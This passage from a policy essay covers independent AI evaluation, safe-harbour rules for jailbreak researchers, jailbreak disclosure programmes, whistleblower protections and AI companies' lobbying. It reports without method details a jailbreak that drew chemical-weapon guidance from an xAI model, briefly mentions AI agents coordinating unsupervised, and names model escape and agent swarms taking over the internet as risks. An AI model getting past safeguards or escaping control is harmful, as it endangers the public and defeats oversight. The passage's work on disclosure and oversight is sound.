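Leicht's plan would fix one of the main weaknesses of METR's position, since Anthropic would hesitate to dismiss an evaluator that the White House had asked it to keep. He also argues that evaluators could be more adversarial if their access no longer depended on the companies' goodwill. But their access would then depend on the White House's goodwill, and a president who lost interest, or who wanted good news about a favoured company, could leave them no stronger than they are now. The plan is worth trying as a temporary step towards a law, but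 it would be a poor permanent arrangement.

### Weak capacity, political misuse and box-ticking

The government's lack of expertise is a good reason to start small, but it doesn't justify leaving everything to private evaluators. Somebody in government has to understand the evaluators' reports well enough to act on them, and Leicht accepts that the evaluators will need supervision too. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a respected testing team within a few years. ARI suggests that the United States do the same, using the special hiring and pay rules of its national laboratories.

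Political misuse is harder to guard against. An official who can halt a dangerous model can also halt a safe one to punish its maker for criticising the president. The June export controls, whatever the reasons for them, showed how quickly the government could remove a product without a public hearing. ARI would let only named senior officials issue emergency orders. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These limits would not stop every abuse, but they are far better than the present system, in which officials already have much of this power with few constraints.

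The companies' own proposals also differ most on what consequences the findings should have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, while Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

Compulsory audits are most likely to fail by becoming box-ticking exercises. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that designing evaluations that measure what the assessors want to know remains "notoriously difficult". If a law requires an annual certificate before anyone knows how to test for misalignment, auditors will check what they can, such as whether the company held the right meetings and filed the right forms. The certificate might then reassure people more than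 it should.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues, more radically, that evaluators reverse the burden of proof by letting companies carry on until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous, when the companies should have to show that it is safe. This fairly describes most American rules. But since nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, a strict burden of proof would amount to a ban on building more capable ones. Some people would welcome that, but they should argue for it directly. A more modest change would put the burden on the company only after an evaluator had found a serious problem. The company would then have to show that it had fixed the problem before using the model more widely.

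### Insurers and customers

Insurers and large customers can also give a finding consequences without waiting for a regulator. An insurer could charge a developer more after a bad audit or refuse to cover it. A bank or government department could make a recent audit a condition of buying a model, and a large contract would give it a strong bargaining position.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes telling a business that uses a model how the model performs in that business's setting, without revealing the developer's trade secrets. The same rule would apply to assessments for procurement or insurance. The public would get a standard statement of what the auditor examined, the overall result and its limitations.

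Insurance will probably work better for ordinary failures than for catastrophes. Insurers set prices from past losses, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. A disaster could also cost far more than any insurer could pay. Customer pressure is also limited, because customers care about risks to themselves, such as leaks of their data, and have less reason to pay for protection against dangers that fall mainly on other people. They also have no influence over a model that the developer uses only internally.

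## Hearing people the company did not choose

Contracted evaluators work with the permission of the company they examine, and the two usually agree in advance which risks to study. Most leading evaluators focus on catastrophic risks and answer mainly to their boards and funders. A parent whose child has come to depend on a chatbot, or a job applicant rejected by a faulty AI tool, has no say in these arrangements.

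A contract can also leave out the most important question. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could study the agents' behaviour but not the decisions of the people who restarted the tests. Independent researchers, rather than a hired evaluator, found OpenAI's agents coordinating on a German wiki. Researchers, employees and the public can notice things that contracted evaluators miss, but companies can shut each of them out.

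### Researchers without a contract

Anyone with an account can look for flaws in a public model, but this often breaks the company's rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, compared the policies of seven AI companies. They found that the terms of service for popular models prohibited much of the research that uncovers safety flaws, including jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Under these terms, a company could close a researcher's account without explanation or appeal, and could even sue the researcher.

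Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. Lawsuits were a more distant threat, but OpenAI had already accused the New York Times of hacking its model to gather evidence for a copyright case.

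Researchers who need their accounts for other work have good reason to be cautious. Some chose tamer problems, and others shared their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway, so nobody knows how many others gave up.

The 2024 proposal asked companies for two kinds of *safe harbour*. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tested its models in good faith, reported flaws promptly and kept the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under the technical one, it would try not to suspend these testers' accounts and would restore any it had suspended by mistake. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or the company could run a transparent appeals process.

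Neither promise would protect someone who used a jailbreak to cause harm, because protection would depend on what the person did. The most important condition was that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith. Brundage and colleagues also oppose blanket immunity and note that companies could make most of these promises by contract without waiting for a law.

#### What companies have adopted

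OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. But a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people for reporting software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing, relaxes some of its terms of service, and supports the researcher if somebody else sues. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but customers do not have to adopt the standard. In a policy on HackerOne's site that was current in June, Anthropic said it would generally presume good faith in people who followed its rules, but kept "final and sole discretion" to decide. The main aim of the 2024 proposal was to end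 this kind of company discretion.

Companies have done more to accept reports than to protect the people who make them. The table covers jailbreaks as of mid-2026. A "universal" jailbreak works on many different harmful requests.

| Company | How an outsider can report a jailbreak | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A public form for universal jailbreaks involving biological threats, an open programme for hacking jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, and a private paid programme | The private programme forbids publication without consent, even after a fix |
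| OpenAI | A private programme for biological threats, paying up to $50,000 | Participants must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in its products | There is nowhere to describe the method, and no guarantee of a response |
| xAI | An email address | At least one serious report got only an automated reply |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Its programme for security flaws excludes jailbreaks |

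Most of this comes from *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), which says that researchers outside the paid programmes have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving biological or chemical weapons. That is slightly too strong, because Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a reporting form, but it fairly describes most of the industry.

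In March, OpenAI also launched a public programme for other safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes jailbreaks but accepts, for example, attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time.

#### One flaw, from discovery to publication

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, had a universal jailbreak to report to xAI. The company's paid programme for security flaws did not accept reports of problems with its models and referred people to an email address. Barton-Cooper emailed screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon.

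Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply and could not tell whether anyone had read the report or fixed the flaw. Nobody was responsible for warning other developers whose models might share it. On 3 August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave disclosed the episode in their article without explaining how the jailbreak worked. Under the usual 90-day rule, the jailbreak could have become public in January.

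xAI may have fixed the flaw without saying so. It may also have been short of staff, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a less innocent reason for such silences, which is that a company that documents a danger creates evidence that could be used against it in court.

In 2025, the group behind the safe harbour proposal set out the infrastructure and practices that outsiders would need to report AI flaws, including safety problems as well as conventional security ones. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, then surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, yet most did not ask specifically for details developers need to fix a flaw, such as the model version and whether the person used it through a website or another company's product.

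FLARE-AI is their replacement, a free online form with eight steps but only six compulsory fields. It produces a single report for all affected developers, AI incident databases and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre acknowledge that it is still a demonstration and delivers reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). A finished version would have let Barton-Cooper warn several developers at once, but it could not have made xAI respond.

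#### Leaks and missing context

Companies have a good reason to want some secrecy. A working jailbreak published before the company fixes it could help people do serious harm, and the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking. This risk justifies delaying publication, and probably keeping the exact prompts and answers secret for much longer.

It does not justify forbidding people to mention flaws the company has already fixed. Such agreements may also stop a researcher from telling a second company that its model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers inform governments and other affected developers straight away, and describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period.

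Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that enable hacking already works much like this. Anyone can take part without a confidentiality agreement, publish once the timing is agreed, and tell other companies. Anthropic set it up after the American government shut down access to Fable 5, reportedly over a jailbreak. Its programme for biological and chemical weapons is still closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the dangers from those weapons are hardly smaller than those from hacking.

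Outsiders can also misjudge what they find. Instructions that look dangerous might not work, or the company might have a second safeguard that would catch anyone who tried to use them. The company usually knows more about this, but it has a reason to play the problem down. It could publish the criteria it uses to grade reports and let an independent expert hear appeals. A researcher can still show that a safeguard fails without understanding the whole company.

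### Employees

Employees have context that outside researchers lack, but they also have more to lose. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. The agreement also forbade people to reveal that it existed, so outsiders could not know how many former employees were staying silent because of it.

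That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give up agreements that ban criticism and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted protection for people who went public after other routes had failed.

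#### What a protected report covers

California's SB 53 now grants part of this. A developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must update the whistleblower every month and inform its directors at least quarterly, except any director accused in the report.

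The protection is narrow. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can use this part of the law. Others have to rely on California's older rules, which protect reports of lawbreaking.

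| Report | Protected by California's whistleblower rules? |
|---|---|
| An engineer tells the attorney general that a large developer skipped a test its own safety framework required | Yes, because breaking the framework breaks the law |
| A member of the risk team tells a manager that a model could help someone kill hundreds of people | Yes |
| A designer with no safety duties makes the same report | Probably not, unless the company has broken a law |
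| An employee tells a manager that a chatbot encourages self-harm | Not as a catastrophic risk, though another law might apply |
| Any of them tells a newspaper | No |

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the rules cover only people whose employment contracts are governed by California law. The rules presumably don't cover METR's team inside Anthropic, since its members are not Anthropic employees. The European Union's general whistleblower directive, which was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, is broader. It protects contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press.

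Even a well-written rule is hard to use if nobody can prove why a company dismissed someone. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her concerns played no part. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that this uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone still at the company.

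The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. In September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" when they asked the Senate for binding safety standards. But they left whistleblower protection out of their minimum demands and listed it among other measures that deserved attention.

#### The 2026 letter on pacing AI

In July 2026 employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the early signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number of signatories later reached 1,171. The signatories warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American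 government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI progress deliberately.

Unlike the 2024 letter, this one was signed by Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), so junior staff took much less of a risk by signing. The signatories also disclosed no wrongdoing and did not ask any company to slow down by itself. The letter was valuable because it showed how widely people inside the companies shared the worry. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed partly to make that common knowledge. He also wanted companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

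Within about a week, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* responded with several proposals for how the government could limit the computing power companies spend on making models more capable. It suggested that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify compliance if the penalties for cheating were harsh, though it described auditors inside the companies as preferable. Employees would also provide a useful second check on auditors' findings, because a company would have to deceive both groups.

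A single resignation may have had more effect on Congress. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people familiar with negotiations over a bipartisan Senate bill said an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motivation for it. Legislators may well pay more attention to someone who gives up a job than to someone who signs a letter that their boss has also signed.

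### The affected public

Researchers and employees mostly raise the problems they know best, which are not always the ones other people face. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in September 2026 that badly designed assessment could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people". Its example was a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers did.

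*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that content problems such as discrimination, abusive language and misinformation made up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents. Companies often exclude these problems from their programmes for reporting flaws. The paper recommends that companies track trends in these problems and give people a dedicated way to report them, even if the existing programmes still exclude them.

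Some harms happen before a model exists. Roberts argues that checks on AI should also cover environmental damage, the treatment of workers and the exploitation of people's data along the supply chain. Testing the finished model might not reveal any of these.

There is a reasonable case for specialists to study catastrophes, as the evaluators do, but not for everyone to. Reported incidents reflect what journalists notice, and one engineered pandemic could do more harm than all biased chatbots combined. Society can also correct frequent, smaller harms after they appear, which may be impossible with a catastrophe. However, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) notes that exploring harms broadly can uncover problems nobody had thought to list.

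Many everyday harms are also easier to study. An ordinary account and some protection from being banned would often be enough for a researcher outside Anthropic to test whether a model gives worse career advice to people with foreign names.

#### Who gets asked, and what changes

AI companies have occasionally asked the public directly what rules their models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI model. They chose the participants to resemble the adult population in age, sex, income and region. Roughly half of the public's rules overlapped with those Anthropic already used. A small experimental model that Anthropic trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than one trained on the company's rules. But Anthropic used only one principle from the exercise, about respecting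 disability rights, in training Claude 3.

In 2025, OpenAI asked over 1,000 people from various countries to judge how its models should respond to difficult requests. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, then adopted some changes and rejected others. In both cases, the company decided how to choose the participants, what to ask them and which answers to accept. Neither exercise let people question whether the company should release a model at all.

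Advisory bodies have a mixed record too. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in 2019 and scrapped it little more than a week later, after thousands of employees objected to a member it had chosen. Meta's Oversight Board has lasted much longer. Meta selected the first four co-chairs, helped choose the other early members and pays for the board through a trust. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its broader recommendations do not. In 2024 Meta agreed to label much more AI-generated content after the board criticised its rules on manipulated video. But the board deals with what people post on Meta's platforms, not with how the company tests its models.

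None of these people represent anyone in particular. A thousand Americans cannot speak for users in India, employees who own shares in their company have interests of their own, and independent researchers are mostly people with technical skills and free time. This hardly matters for questions of fact, because a jailbreak works regardless of who found it. It matters much more in deciding which harms deserve attention or how much risk is acceptable. Elected representatives have the best claim to make those decisions, but even a House of Commons committee could not get METR's unredacted assessment from Anthropic.

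Companies could improve their own public consultations without waiting for legislators. An independent organisation could draw participants by lot from the countries where a model is widely used and let them help set the questions. The company could then publicly answer each recommendation by a fixed date, as Meta already has to do for its Oversight Board.

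## Judging why a company asks to be overseen

Since 2023, the leaders of several frontier developers have asked legislators to regulate them, which few industries do. On a generous reading, they are frightened of what they are building and want a law that slows their rivals too, because a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff. On a suspicious reading, they want rules that their own company can easily meet, that burden competitors more, or that keep legislatures from passing stricter ones.

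Some of the fear is clearly genuine. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety lead still at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. But frightened people can also have shares and a product to protect, so the same company, or even the same person, may ask for oversight out of both fear and self-interest.

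### How a company can gain from rules that bind it

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the companies it should restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually get the regulation they want, because a rule matters far more to the firms it covers than to any one member of the public. The firms also know the subject best, so officials rely on them for facts. AI regulation looks unusually vulnerable to capture because governments need developers' help even to design the tests.

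A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose every developer had to pay $1 million a year for an audit. A company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with $5 million would spend 20%. Philip Morris, the leading American cigarette maker, supported a 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation. Its rivals called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", partly because limits on advertising make it hard for other brands to catch up.

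Most proposals for AI try to avoid this by exempting small companies. The framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) covers only models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. A $1 million audit would hardly be a barrier for a company just above the revenue threshold, since it would cost 0.2% of that revenue. Khan (2026) still warned in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that audits and tests in a similar plan from OpenAI could work as a "tollbooth" for start-ups reaching the frontier. The burden on start-ups would depend on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays.

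A limit on how fast companies develop AI could be worth more to a leading company than any compliance cost, because slowing every company tends to keep the leader ahead. Pre-emption, a federal law's power to override state laws, could also be very valuable to a company, because it can replace several strict state laws with one mild federal law.

### Why a call for audits reveals little

If a sincere company and one that is pretending would say the same thing, hearing it doesn't help anyone tell them apart. An action does help if someone who is pretending would lose more by taking it, and economists call this a "costly signal". For example, a five-year guarantee is better evidence of quality than a seller's praise for the product, because the guarantee would ruin a seller of bad goods.

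The figures below are invented for illustration. In this example, half of all companies sincerely want oversight and the other half are only looking after themselves.

| What the company does | Share of sincere companies that would do it | Share of self-interested companies that would do it | Chance that a company doing it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for audits | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Admits an evaluator it can dismiss | 70% | 35% | 67% |
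| Accepts a check it cannot revoke | 40% | 5% | 89% |

Out of 100 sincere companies and 100 self-interested ones, 95 of the sincere and 80 of the self-interested would call for audits. A company that calls for audits therefore has about a 54% chance of being sincere, barely better than the 50% it started with. Only 45 companies would accept the irrevocable check, and 40 of them would be sincere, so a company that accepts it has about an 89% chance of being sincere.

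Refusing the irrevocable check would be much weaker evidence of a company's motives than accepting it. On these figures, a company that refused would still have a 39% chance of being sincere, because most sincere companies would refuse too. They might worry about leaks, or about a government abusing the power.

### What OpenAI has asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models, with the power to take a licence away. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits, and said the rules should not burden small companies.

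A month later, journalists published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose models such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's "high-risk" category. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. That May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead, although the licensing agency he had proposed in 2023 would presumably have required similar approval.

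OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, partly returned to his earlier position. It asked Congress to require federal testing of the most capable models before release and yearly independent audits of large developers, to protect whistleblowers, and to preserve liability for severe harms. But the testers could only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. If the testers missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan points out that the rule would therefore bind companies least when the testers were most overloaded.

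Government testers would also develop their methods with the companies. Khan thinks this would give the industry more lasting influence than the wording of the law would, because whoever designs the measure of how far AI is improving itself also decides what counts as dangerous.

OpenAI calls its approach to state laws "reverse federalism". States pass similar laws first, and Congress then adopts the common parts and overrides the states on the same risks. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised California, New York and Illinois for moving towards a common baseline. Khan worries that Congress could cancel California's working law years before the federal testing methods exist.

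A proposal in Massachusetts has tested OpenAI's enthusiasm for state laws. In July 2026 the state's Senate voted to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risks, which would go further than the compliance audits in Illinois. The evaluations would happen every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) covers OpenAI's objections.

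OpenAI's own plan calls for periodic technical assessments by outsiders, so when it opposed the Massachusetts proposal it was resisting something fairly close to what it says it wants. A company that wants one national standard can still oppose a different state rule without hypocrisy. The proposal may fail anyway, because the House version of the bill leaves it out and the whole bill will lapse unless both chambers agree by 5 January (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

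### What Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic also had reservations about SB 1047. It first asked California to remove from the bill the state's power to sue a company before any harm had happened. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. It later supported the weaker transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Amodei explained this caution in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the June framework. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thought the risks had since become clear enough for binding rules. He wanted AI to be regulated like aircraft, with compulsory testing and a government able to block or reverse a release.

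This explanation is plausible, and METR's difficulties with much newer models support it. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which could build its business during the years when it thought strict rules were premature.

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei went further and argued that the industry should slow down. Earlier that year he had called substantially slowing the technology untenable. He said he changed his mind because of the speed at which AI was improving AI and the attack on Hugging Face. The essay appeared three days after news of Coxon's resignation, which may have affected its timing, but the plan to embed evaluators probably took longer than that to work out.

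The other chief executives' endorsements of the plan belong in the first row of the table above because they included no commitments. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the plan, but Google opposed Anthropic over Massachusetts that same month.

Anthropic's steps in November were more substantial. Amodei outlined a federal law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and a slower pace at the frontier overall. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes what Anthropic adopted without waiting for the law. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

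Anthropic has accepted a wait of 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. A company might choose the shorter wait sincerely, because it could not sustain the full one alone, or out of self-interest, because 14 days disrupts its work very little. The six-week delay looks like a bigger sacrifice, but outsiders cannot tell whether the training would have started in November. METR's team inside Anthropic could check the company's earlier schedules and report what they show.

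Investors seemed to like the announcement. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, after falling below their listing price the week before. One morning's rise can have many causes, but if promises of caution raise the share price, a company that cares only about its share price will make them too.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the company said the draft represented the proposals in its June framework. The draft was clearly weaker than the framework in several places.

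| | Anthropic's proposals in June | Its draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | The government could block or reverse a release after outside testing | The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court first |
| Choosing evaluators | The government would do the testing, or authorise and inspect those who did | Evaluators would register with the department and certify themselves |
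| Overriding states | Only through a federal law at least as strong as the framework | State rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports would go |

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out the conditions for blocking a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

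The word "imminent" in Anthropic's bill would cause the most trouble. In September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A court could easily agree that this danger was foreseeable and still refuse to block anything, because a danger six months away is not imminent. The bill might therefore not have let the government act on the danger that Amodei used to justify slowing down.

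Hashim (2026) describes further obstacles in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The department could also never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could tighten the rules, and doing so might take years.

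#### Anthropic's explanation

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, posted a response within days, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices wanted to see what the framework might look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. He defended a role for the courts because the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. The damage thresholds came from California's law, and he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them.

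Cimino also promised to revise the language on pre-emption to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation somewhere. This plausibly explains how a weak clause gets into a bill, but Mowshowitz replied that a draft from Anthropic tends to anchor the negotiations, so the clause was a bad place to start even as a compromise.

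According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei went further in admitting fault in December, saying that his staff had exceeded their task by writing a complete document, that its language on pre-emption was too broad, and that he had not read it himself. He insisted that Anthropic's position had not changed and said he would personally join its lobbying in the coming months.

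Amodei may well be telling the truth when he says he hasn't read it. If so, his essays are a poor guide to what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for, and people judging the company should read the bills. The revised text will be better evidence of what Anthropic wants than either explanation.

### Political spending

Companies and their leaders also try to influence who writes the rules. Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It opposed Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own political groups.

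In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In June Amodei said Anthropic would also spend substantial money supporting its new policy proposals. Its staff have made much smaller contributions. In *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, Beale (2026) reported that they made these donations while the state's lawmakers were considering AI rules.

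Personal donations are weak evidence about a company. The Massachusetts donations do not show that Anthropic was buying votes, and Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. But a company's president has far more say in its policy than ordinary staff do, so Brockman's support for a group that fought the author of a safety law is harder to dismiss.

Anthropic's $20 million fits its speeches better, since the money went to people who want more regulation. But a skeptic could reply that a company seeking rules that suited it would spend the same way, so spending is better evidence of which side a company is on than of its motives.

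### Two opposite accusations

#### Capture by safety advocates

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulation and of damaging start-ups by encouraging state laws. The best version of this argument does not assume greed. People who share a set of beliefs about AI founded Anthropic, work for the evaluators, fund many of them and help write the bills. A law requiring approval from qualified evaluators would give this small group power over companies whose leaders think its fears are exaggerated. The group's predictions are also hard to refute, because they concern disasters that have not happened yet.

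The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar alliance in 1983. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed the legal shops. The two groups didn't have to cooperate. In AI, sincere advocates could likewise make the moral case for rules that a leading company profits from.

Anthropic does have a lot to gain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". EconoTimes reports that some critics also think Anthropic's strategy would hurt developers of open models. This worry is reasonable because a developer cannot recall a model after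 releasing its weights, even if a regulator orders it to.

Safety advocates were among the fiercest critics of Anthropic's draft bill. Calvin said it made him "viscerally angry", and staff at LawAI and AVERI criticised it too. This suggests that the advocates and the company are not working as one operation. The small circle is still a problem, but the remedy is to bring in more kinds of evaluator, which most of these advocates already want.

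#### Evading regulation by proposing it

Other critics think Anthropic and OpenAI call for regulation in order to get less of it. Their evidence in Anthropic's case is that the draft it gave Congress in confidence was much easier on the company than its public framework. People tend to ask for what they really want when they expect the request to stay private.

Hashim argues that the draft could have made dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. It would have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Stanciuc reports that it also barred every federal agency except Commerce from suspending one, although Cimino said it would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits, which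 is much how the pollution auditors of Gujarat behaved.

A more sympathetic explanation is that Anthropic might sincerely want AI regulation but, after the export controls of June 2026, still insist on a judge to prevent political abuse. But the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation also involves a judge, and it would let officials act first, while Anthropic's draft would have made them go to court before acting. That difference is serious when a model might be about to cause a catastrophe, and it is hard to see why preventing political abuse required going to court first.

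The critics are mostly right about the draft, but it is only part of Anthropic's record. Anthropic also embedded METR's team and took a harder line than its rivals in Massachusetts, neither of which it needed to do if it merely wanted to avoid scrutiny. Both actions fit better with a company that fears both the technology and the government, and whose lobbyists gave too much weight to the fear of government.

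### The "race to the top"

Amodei answers the charge of self-interest by saying that Anthropic uses competition to improve the whole industry. For example, when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can create similar pressure.

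He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the race. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the tradeoff, and says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

Some evidence supports him. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and six companies agreed to hire outside auditors less than three months after Anthropic promised to embed evaluators. But governments were also increasing their pressure at the time, especially after the attack on Hugging Face, so it is hard to say how much credit Anthropic deserves. Companies can also follow each other in weakening their commitments, as the changes to their promises to pause suggest.

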